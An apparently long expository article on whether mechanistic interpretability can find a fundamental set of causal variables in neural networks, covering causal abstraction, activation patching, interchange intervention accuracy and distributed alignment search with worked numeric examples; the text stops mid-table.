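# Whether mechanistic interpretability can identify a fundamental set of causal variables in neural networks

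## What a fundamental set of causal variables would be

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained neural networks work internally. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so training produces millions or billions of numbers that give useful answers in ways nobody specified. Researchers look for internal quantities that cause those answers, such as a variable in a language model that represents whether a bracket is still open. They have not settled whether a network has one privileged set of such variables or many sets that explain it about equally well. The answer affects how informative a single finding is. For example, if a safety team searches a model for a variable that tracks deception and finds none, that result is much more informative if there is only one right set to search.

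### Networks as causal models

The first layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called an activation vector. Each later layer turns the previous vector into a new one, and the last vector gives the output. Each entry in a vector is the activation of one neuron. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, using weights set by training, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

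Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one activation vector for each. Attention heads move information between these vectors, while MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, transform each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel by which a transformer's components communicate.

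A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value or replaces its rule, and the variables that depend on it are then recomputed. The Stanford AI Lab uses the task of adding three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, as an introductory example. One causal model of this task has three variables besides the inputs: *S* = *a* + *b*, *w* = *c*, and the total *T* = *S* + *w*. On the input 1, 3, 5, *S* is 4, *w* is 5 and *T* is 9. If an intervention sets *S* to 9 without changing the inputs, *w* is still 5, so *T* becomes 14 instead of 9. Another model, which adds *b* and *c* first, gives the same total on every input but has no variable *S* to intervene on.

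A neural network already fits the definition. Its activations are the variables, and its weights and nonlinear functions supply the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

### Information and use

Suppose a small network performs the addition with three hidden neurons. L1 holds *c*, L2 holds a copy of *a*, and L3 holds *a* + *b*. The output neuron adds L1 and L3 and gives L2 a weight of zero. Anyone who records L2 over many inputs can read *a* from it perfectly. But setting L2 to a million doesn't change the output, because the network doesn't use the copy of *a* in L2.

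Researchers usually read information out of a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where information is available but not used. Language models encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it.

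Interventions provide stronger evidence, but Hu and colleagues also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If disabling an attention head hurts performance, the head matters, but a head with a different job might have produced the same drop. Later components can also partly compensate for the loss, which affects the size of the drop. Identifying a role requires testing a more specific prediction. In the small adding network, silencing L3 shows only that L3 matters. If changing L3 from 4 to 9 raises the output by exactly 5, whatever the value of *c*, that is evidence that L3 works as a partial sum.

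### Complete knowledge and the choice of variables

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network. Each neuron's activation is a causal variable, and together the activations form a complete set. But the full list doesn't answer the questions people actually ask, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, therefore described the task as faithfully aggregating many microvariables into a few macrovariables. The remaining question is whether any smaller or more meaningful set is more fundamental than the alternatives.

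One reason for doubt comes from the philosophy of causation. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line, with positions *P*₁ and *P*₂, each of which stays put unless something moves it. Define two new variables, *C* = 2*P*₁ + *P*₂ and *D* = *P*₁ + 2*P*₂. Each pair determines the other, so any statement about the system in terms of one pair can be translated into the other. If the positions are 2 and 3, then *C* = 7 and *D* = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both *C* (to 3) and *D* (to 6). Conversely, changing only *C*, to 4, requires moving both particles, to 0 and 4. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended the result to linear structural equation models generally, and asked how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, could help to choose between sets.

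*The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) starts from the opposite assumption, that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. Most people would share the intuition about the particles, because the positions belong to separate places, while changing *C* alone requires coordinated changes in two places. Spirtes accepts that this difference might settle the matter for particles, but notes that it doesn't help with variables such as GDP and inflation, which have no separate locations. It also seems to help little with networks, because a programmer can change a mixture of activations about as easily as a single one, even though neurons have separate addresses in memory. If one set of variables in a network is privileged, the reason is probably how the network processes them afterward.

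One precise definition of "fundamental" always gives a unique answer. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) groups together all the detailed states of a cause that, when set by experiment, lead to the same probability distribution over effects. This grouping, called the fundamental causal partition, is the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information. The paper tests the method on a simulation of 100 neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar tends to produce a pulse in half of the neurons, and a vertical bar tends to produce a 30 Hz rhythm in the same half. The other half often falls into a conspicuous rhythm unrelated to the image, which the method correctly leaves out. The method recovers the cause as a variable with four values (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, or neither).

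This is less than interpretability researchers want. The method returns one variable with four values, but it does not establish that this variable consists of two separate yes-or-no variables. The problem is worse for a deterministic network. If the effect of interest is the output, two hidden states belong together exactly when they lead to the same output, so the partition of the adding network's hidden layer just relabels the total and no longer contains *S* and *w*. Uniqueness was easy to get because the definition covers only the hidden layer's effect on the output, not the steps that produce it.

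### Neurons, features and circuits

Neurons were the natural first candidates for the basic variables. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans, and changing their activation affects behaviour connected with each concept. Most researchers therefore moved to other units, although some have recently argued for neurons again.

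The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions in activation space overlap. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but when *d* is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

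In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a direction or learned unit in activation space that researchers take to represent one property, but usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, including single neurons and linear directions, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

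According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store variables in directions or flat subspaces of activation space. In the simple formal version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), every concept has its own vector, and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. A blue square would be the "blue" vector plus the "square" vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) places this hypothesis between a stricter one, in which the neurons are the meaningful axes, and a looser one, in which information may be stored in arbitrary curved subspaces. Researchers have to consider more candidate variables under a looser hypothesis.

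A circuit is a part of the network's computation graph that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges carry information between them. A well-known example is a group of attention heads in a language model that identifies the indirect object of a clause, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary".

### Five demands

People who hope for a fundamental set of variables usually want it to meet several requirements. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls units "canonical" only if they are unique, complete and atomic. Much of the debate concerns two further requirements, that the variables be native to the network and that other networks or tasks share them.

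A set of causal variables is unique if no rival set explains the network as well. A network might carry *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate neurons and add them only at the end. Overwriting the neurons for *a* and *b* then changes the output as a model with *a* + *b* predicts, and overwriting those for *b* and *c* changes it as a model with *b* + *c* predicts. Both explanations pass, so neither is unique. In the earlier network, L3 holds *a* + *b*. The second explanation fails there if one looks only at the neurons the output uses, because L1 and L3 do not determine *b* + *c*. But mixtures of L1 and L3 like *C* and *D* remain possible even in that network, so whether a set is unique always depends on which rivals one admits.

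In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) narrow down the rival sets of variables by how efficiently they describe activations. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the inputs include a rich variety of combinations. They then prove that no other dictionary of the same size describes the vectors with equally few directions per input, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They give the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word until they see a tree without a sidewalk. Whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions has to be tested by experiment.

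To be complete, the set must leave out nothing causally relevant. *S* and *w* together are complete for the total, but *S* alone is not. Spirtes gives the example of doctors who measured total cholesterol before learning that one component, LDL, causes heart attacks while another, HDL, prevents them. Total cholesterol was incomplete because it didn't distinguish between the two. Leask and colleagues found a comparable gap in dictionaries of features learned from language models. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved its reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

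An atomic variable does not split into further variables. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every case, and "blue" is atomic. Nine units, one for each combination, can too, but "blue square" splits into "blue" and "square". A method that rewards using few units at a time will favour the nine, because each input then needs one active unit instead of two. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Leask and colleagues found a learned feature for Einstein that decomposed into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Their larger dictionaries were thus more complete but less atomic, which shows that the two requirements can conflict.

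A variable is native if the network's own computation uses it. L3 meets this requirement, but L2 does not. The architecture is sometimes evidence of which variables are native. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions as a "privileged basis". Barez and colleagues note that nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream. They also warn about explanations based on a simpler network trained to imitate the original. The simpler network may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, and those would not be native however well they predicted the output.

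A variable is shared if other networks, or the same network on other tasks, also have it. For example, two networks that add *a*, *b* and *c* share a variable if both compute *a* + *b* first. If one computes *b* + *c* first instead, their outputs match but their intermediate variables differ. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They judge the evidence for weak universality to be better.

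### Two places to start

Some researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In the procedure Geiger describes, the researcher states a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, matches each variable in the hypothesis to some part of the network, intervenes on both, and compares the results. If the results agree, the relation between the hypothesis and the network is called causal abstraction. Such an explanation has a clear meaning and can be shown to be wrong. But the researcher has to think of the right algorithm first and then find which parts of the network implement it, and the Stanford AI Lab concedes that the number of possible matches is astronomically large. A researcher who tests the wrong ones may miss structure that exists.

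Others decompose the network first and interpret the pieces afterwards. They might train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few active units at a time, and then work out what each unit responds to. They can do this without a hypothesis about the algorithm, but they still have to assume what kind of component to study. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is true of unsupervised methods in general, and that studying single neurons will reveal little if the network stores its information in subspaces that span many neurons. The paper's evidence favours a less familiar unit, a product of two vectors, one for a role (such as the subject of a sentence) and one for whatever fills it.

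Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighboring levels. Someone who finds a neuron selective for a property should check whether the wider population still carries the computation without that neuron, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough. Past results differ. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding every individually selective neuron, while in some image networks, researchers found single interpretable units whose manipulation changed the network's behavior.

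## When a network counts as computing a high-level variable

The theory of causal abstraction provides a criterion for when a network computes the variables of a given algorithm. Its standard illustration is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates have not shown success.

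The natural algorithm for four binary inputs, A1 to A4, has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is the XNOR of A1 and A2, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 is the XNOR of A3 and A4, and the answer C is the XNOR of B1 and B2.

A network can always give the right answer without computing both B1 and B2. It could use a lookup table with sixteen entries, which computes neither, or it could compute only B1 and leave everything else to the last step. Interventions can distinguish these cases. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the algorithm that computes both variables has B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. Setting B1 to 0 makes B1 and B2 equal, so C becomes 1. If a network computes B1, some change to its activations should change its output in the same way, on this input and on every other.

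### Matching interventions

Write L for the low-level model (the network) and H for the high-level model (the algorithm). Run(L) is the list of values that all of L's variables take when it runs, and Run(L_i) is the same list after an intervention i. Two maps connect the models. The map τ (tau) turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

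τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. To get the left side, intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To get the right side, translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both routes have to end in the same state, including the intermediate variables. The maps also have to reach every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it that one cares about, so that no part of the algorithm lacks a counterpart in the network.

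Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* for models with random variables, where both sides of its equation are probability distributions. They use the cholesterol case to show how the condition can fail. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so no single rule for how total cholesterol affects heart disease can satisfy the equation.

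In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that the condition is too easy to meet. In one example, two models have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In the copying model, X2 copies X1, and the only allowed interventions set X1. In the independent model, neither variable affects the other, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", and does the same for 0, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 in only one. This is possible because ω can pair interventions that don't correspond under τ, which here maps every state to itself. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω, so that a low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if both leave the same high-level states possible.

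### One group of neurons for each variable

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction, a still stricter definition, to be the most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group for any variables left over. A separate map computes each high-level variable from its group alone, and the equation has to hold for interventions that set whole groups.

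Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every such grouping amounts to three steps: drop the variables that belong to no group, merge each group into one variable, and merge values that the algorithm does not distinguish. They illustrate the last step with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Because the bird pecks at both crimson and scarlet, the two merge into one value.

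Some sensible summaries don't fit this definition. Beckers and Halpern describe an object in the earth's gravity by its velocity, height and mass, and then by its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so they can't be computed from separate groups of variables. The same problem arises in a network when a neuron contributes to several concepts.

### A worked example

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that meets the definition exactly. Four inputs, x1 to x4, feed four hidden units:

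h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum h1 + h2 is therefore the distance between the first two inputs, and h3 + h4 is the distance between the other two. A second hidden layer compares the distances:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

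The output is y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4), and the network's answer is "true" if y is 0. Three inputs cover the main cases:

| Input | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

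The last two output weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, the input 1, 0, 0, 1 would give y = 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "false".

The group for B1 is h1 and h2, and its map returns 1 if the two are equal. Neither h1 nor h2 alone determines B1. For instance, h1 is 0 when the first pair is 1, 1 and when it is 0, 1, but B1 differs between these cases. The group for B2 is h3 and h4. The output y corresponds to C, and the second hidden layer doesn't correspond to any high-level variable.

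We can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1 but set h1 and h2 to 1 and 0, the values they take when the first pair is 1, 0. The second layer then receives the same numbers as in the last row of the table, so y falls to 0 and the answer becomes "true". The algorithm also gives "true" when B1 is set to 0. Setting h1 and h2 to 0 and 1 has the same effect, because the second layer uses only their sum. The map can therefore treat both settings as B1 = 0.

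Even an exact abstraction can fail on activations that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues define the maps only on activations that some input produces, and h1 and h2 are never both 1, because x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. If we set both to 1 while the second pair matches, the rule "h1 equals h2" would give B1 = 1, and the algorithm would predict "true". But y would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network would output "false".

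*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, also gives a larger version with three shapes that each correspond to a pair of numbers. With binary inputs, k1 + k2 would be enough to produce the answer, but here the 0.99 terms are necessary because two mismatched pairs can have different distances, which makes k1 + k2 nonzero. For example, the pentagon is about 1.58 from the square and 1.30 from the triangle. The paper's code checks the match on all 81 inputs and in every case where intermediate values come from one or two other inputs (81² and 81³ combinations, respectively).

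In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions suits which situation. They add a stricter definition, which requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to particular rules in the network. The small hand-built network also meets this definition, at least on normal activations. The rule for B1 corresponds to the rules for h1 and h2, and the rule for C corresponds to everything after the first hidden layer.

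### Abstraction after an alignment map

Training rarely produces such tidy groups. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with a tiny network for logical AND. The network has two hidden units, h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. Because (h1, h2) is (x1, x2) rotated by 20 degrees, each hidden unit mixes both inputs.

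Suppose a researcher takes h1 to be the network's variable for the first input. On the input 0, 1, the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing h1 with 0.60, its value on the input 1, 1, should make the answer "true". But the sum is then 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate with 1 and reapplies the rotation, the units hold 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is now 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network has a separate variable for each input, but these variables are the coordinates before the rotation, not the individual neurons.

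The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible re-description of the activations. H is an abstraction of L after an alignment map if some allowed map turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues call the map a translation and propose this relation as the definition of implementing a computation. The definition depends on which maps are allowed, which could be only rotations, all linear maps or every invertible map.

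Setting one of the new variables usually means changing several neurons at once, but this can still count as an intervention. Similarly, the digits of a whole number can be treated as its variables, so that setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397. Changes to different digits can be made in either order, and a second change to the same digit overwrites the first. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, proves that interventions obtained from an invertible map always have both properties, so the new variables behave like separate parts.

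Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that an algorithm fully matched a trained network only after they rotated the network's activations. They trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors, then measured how often interventions on its activations had the effect that the algorithm predicts, where chance is about 50%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron grouping closest to their best rotation reached 73%. The rotation itself, found with distributed alignment search (DAS), reached 100%. Rotation did not make every algorithm fit, as an alternative that stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step never exceeded 55%.

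### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Other alignment maps give less intuitive results. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 equals XNOR(A1, A2), as B1 does. A single rule computes the final answer, D2, from all four inputs, and the output C copies it. No variable represents whether A3 equals A4.

Still, D1 and D2 together determine B2. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "true", the second pair must match too. In general, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). The map from (D1, D2) to (D1, XNOR(D1, D2)) is invertible, because applying XNOR with D1 again gives back D2. Rewriting the rival circuit in these variables produces exactly the original algorithm, with B1 computed from the first pair, B2 from the second, and C from B1 and B2.

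Setting B1 to 0 is more complicated in the rival circuit than in the original, because it requires fixing D1 at 0 and also replacing D2's rule with one that ignores A1 and A2. Fixing D1 alone would not affect the answer, since nothing downstream uses D1, and it would alter XNOR(D1, D2), which stands for B2. To keep B2 equal to XNOR(A3, A4) while D1 is 0, D2 has to be 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ.

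On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, for example, D1 and D2 both start at 1. After the intervention both are 0 and the answer is "false", which matches the original algorithm's output for B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. The new rule for D2 also depends on earlier interventions. If one of them set B2 to 1, D2 no longer responds to A3 and A4, and setting B1 to 0 has to hold D2 at 0 on every input. Geiger and colleagues handle such cases by counting any operation that turns old rules into new ones as an intervention.

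With these operations, the rival circuit fully satisfies the matching condition. But D1 carries information that the circuit never uses, like the unused copy of *a* in the adding network. The operations affect the output only by rewriting D2, which is the answer.

### Which maps let the rival circuit pass

If researchers allow no re-description, the rival circuit fails. B1 needs D1, which leaves only D2 for B2. But D2 is 1 whether both pairs match or neither does, so D2 alone does not determine B2.

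Linear maps to two new coordinates, one for B1 and one for B2, don't help either if D1 and D2 are activations with values 0 and 1. In run P of the circuit, (D1, D2) is (0, 0), so B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. In run Q, it is (1, 0), so B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. Exchanging the B1 coordinates between these runs should give B1 = B2 = 1 in P and B1 = B2 = 0 in Q. Both runs should then output "true", which requires D2 = 1 in each. But exchanging a linear coordinate between two vectors leaves their sum unchanged. The two values of D2 added up to 0 before the exchange, so they can't both be 1 after it.

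If every invertible map is allowed, the circuit passes, because the XNOR map is invertible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* requires an alignment map to work on one layer at a time, but this still permits the XNOR map, since D1 and D2 can be in the same layer. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which maps are allowed. The trained network counts as implementing the equality algorithm even if only linear maps are allowed, while the rival circuit doesn't count under linear maps but does under unrestricted ones.

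### What each answer commits one to

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the rival circuit does implement the algorithm, because someone who knows the map can produce every effect the algorithm predicts and can change one high-level variable without changing the others. This control is enough if a causal explanation only has to support such manipulation.

According to the paper, a part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the original algorithm, B2 meets all three conditions. If the task is about faces and someone sets B2 to 0 while both faces smile, B2 misrepresents them as different, and the answer is wrong. No single variable plays this role in the rival circuit, so Geiger and colleagues tie the representation to the operations that would put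 the circuit into the relevant state. They also accept that, with unrestricted maps and a few mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm. We then learn little from implementation alone, and they judge separately whether it explains anything.

People who think control is not enough for a network to compute a variable must say what else is required. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats implementation as a fact about a system's own organisation, and requires the system's mechanisms to make systematic differences to later states under relevant interventions. This seems to count against D1, because no later state depends on it. But the rival circuit also responds correctly to the complicated interventions that rewrite D2, so the objection works only if there is a reason to consider those interventions irrelevant.

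Allowing only linear maps would settle the case, but it could exclude structure that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position in a sequence as the vector's length. No linear map can separate the two. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

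The two answers also differ in how much they let us predict. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses the original algorithm, they should still solve the task when arrows replace the faces, because they only have to feed the new comparison into B2. A child who worked like the rival circuit would have no separate comparison to reuse, since the rule for D2 takes in all four objects at once. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that an algorithm better predicts behavior on new inputs when its variables are native to how the system works. Under the permissive definition, both children would count as implementing the algorithm if they gave the same answers on every shape and face, even though they could still give different answers on arrows.

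## How a proposed variable is tested by swapping activations

Causal abstraction requires the network and the proposed algorithm to agree on every input and under every relevant intervention. Researchers can check every case in a network with a few binary inputs, but a language model has far too many cases, so they test a sample. While running the network on one input, they replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, then count how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Each swap is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching.

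### One swap, step by step

Suppose a researcher proposes that h1 and h2 in the hand-built equality network together hold B1, the variable for whether the first pair matches.

1. The researcher picks a base input, 1, 0, 0, 1. Neither pair matches, so B1 and B2 are both 0 and the answer is "true".
2. They pick a source input, 0, 0, 1, 1. Both pairs match, so B1 and B2 are both 1 and the answer is again "true".
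3. In the algorithm, they keep the base input but give B1 its value from the source. Now B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so the algorithm predicts "false".
4. In the network, they record h1 and h2 on the source input (0 and 0), then run the base input with those values in place of the usual 1 and 0. The other two units keep their base values, 0 and 1, so y = 0.01 and the network outputs "false".

The network and the algorithm agree. This pair of inputs is a demanding test because both give "true" when run normally, so the network would still have output "true" if the swap had done nothing or had just copied the source's answer.

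The researcher does not have to specify how h1 and h2 encode B1. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that running the same inputs through both models shows which activations correspond to which value of B1. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of B1, no such correspondence exists and the hypothesis is false.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

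Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Swapping h1 and h2 together scores 100% in the hand-built network. Suppose the researcher had instead proposed that h1 alone holds B1. The second pair doesn't affect whether a swap succeeds, so sixteen cases cover everything:

| First pair in the base | Source 0, 0 | Source 1, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 0, 1 |
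|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 1, 0 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 0, 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The network gives the predicted output in 11 of 16 cases, so IIA is 69%.

With a two-valued output, chance is usually about 50%, but the exact figure depends on the inputs. A swap that has no effect leaves the base answer in place, which is correct whenever the algorithm predicts no change. In the table, base and source have the same value of B1 in half the cases, so a useless location would score 50%. If the algorithm predicted a change less often, it would score higher. h1 does not hold B1, but it scores 69%, well above chance, because it holds part of what B1 depends on.

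IIA also depends only on outputs. In a comparison of several such tests on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and colleagues point out that even a score of 100% does not establish a valid causal abstraction. In their extreme example, the network and the algorithm both always give the same constant output, so the algorithm scores 100% whatever its intermediate steps are.

### Distributed alignment search

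In a trained network, the variable may lie along directions that mix many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns those directions. For an activation vector with *d* entries and a subspace of *k* dimensions, it learns a matrix *R* with *k* rows and *d* columns. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are perpendicular to each other. The swap is then

h′ = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

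The bracketed term is the difference between the two activation vectors. Multiplying by *R* gives the *k* coordinates of that difference within the subspace, and Rᵀ turns them back into a vector of *d* activations. Adding this vector to h_base replaces the base component in the subspace with the source component and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

In the rotated AND network from the previous section, the direction for the first input is *R* = (0.94, 0.34). The base input 0, 1 gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input 1, 0 gives (0.94, 0.34), so the source minus the base is (1.28, −0.60). The coordinate of this difference along *R* is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60, or about 1. Adding one unit of *R* to the base activations gives (0.60, 1.28), the same activations that produced "true" before. The algorithm also gives "true", because its first input is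 now the source's 1 and its second is still the base's 1. Without the swap, the base and source inputs both give "false".

To find *R*, researchers start from an arbitrary rotation and make many swaps. IIA is a count, which gradient descent cannot improve directly, so they minimise a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | h′)

where y* is the answer the algorithm gives after the matching intervention, p is the probability the network assigns to that answer after the swap, and the sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs. Training changes only *R*, and the network's own weights stay frozen. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, each gets its own rows of *R*, and each can take its value from a different source input.

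Researchers using DAS have to choose the layer and the size of the subspace themselves, so they try a few of each, train a separate *R* for every combination and compare the scores. In a language model they also have to choose which token's activations to edit. They should then test the best-scoring combination on pairs not used for training or selection, because a large *R* has enough parameters to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Even a good score on new pairs may not be conclusive, since researchers dispute how often a swap works through a pathway that is normally inactive.

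### What the first searches found

DAS's perfect score on hierarchical equality depended on the layer and the size of the subspace. In the first hidden layer, which had sixteen neurons, Geiger and colleagues obtained 88% with one dimension for each of the two variables, 97% with two, and 100% with eight, at which point the two subspaces together filled the layer. With eight dimensions each, the score fell to 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third. A plausible reason is that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then, as the hand-built network does in its second layer. These scores are for the pairs used to train *R*, but overfitting is a small concern because there were 640,000 pairs and a sixteen-dimensional rotation has at most 256 numbers to learn.

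A perfect score does not show what the subspace contains. If a network copied the first two objects forward and compared them later, swapping both copies at once would change the output exactly as swapping B1 does. The location would then score 100% without holding the result of any comparison. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation inside the subspace for B1 to test whether part of it held the identity of the first object. IIA was 51%, which suggests that the network had stored the relation and discarded the objects.

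The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model. The task was to say whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies its replacement, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found subspaces for both, with an IIA of 100% in the ninth layer. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, scoring up to 98%. The variable therefore passed the swap test but was not atomic in the first section's terms, because it was made up of two stored words.

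### Boundless DAS and the first large model

Trying every subspace size is impractical when the activation vector has thousands of entries. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It rotates the whole vector and gives each coordinate *i* a weight between 0 and 1:

m_i = σ((i − b)/β) · σ((b′ − i)/β)

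Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *b* and *b′* are learned boundaries. The edited coordinate is m_i times its source value plus (1 − m_i) times its base value. Coordinates well inside the boundaries come almost entirely from the source, and those well outside come almost entirely from the base. During training, β shrinks towards zero, sharpening the boundaries. For the final test, every m_i is either 0 or 1.

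Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was small even by the standards of the following year or two, but far larger than anything researchers had tested this way before. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to answer "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly scored as follows:

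| What the algorithm computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
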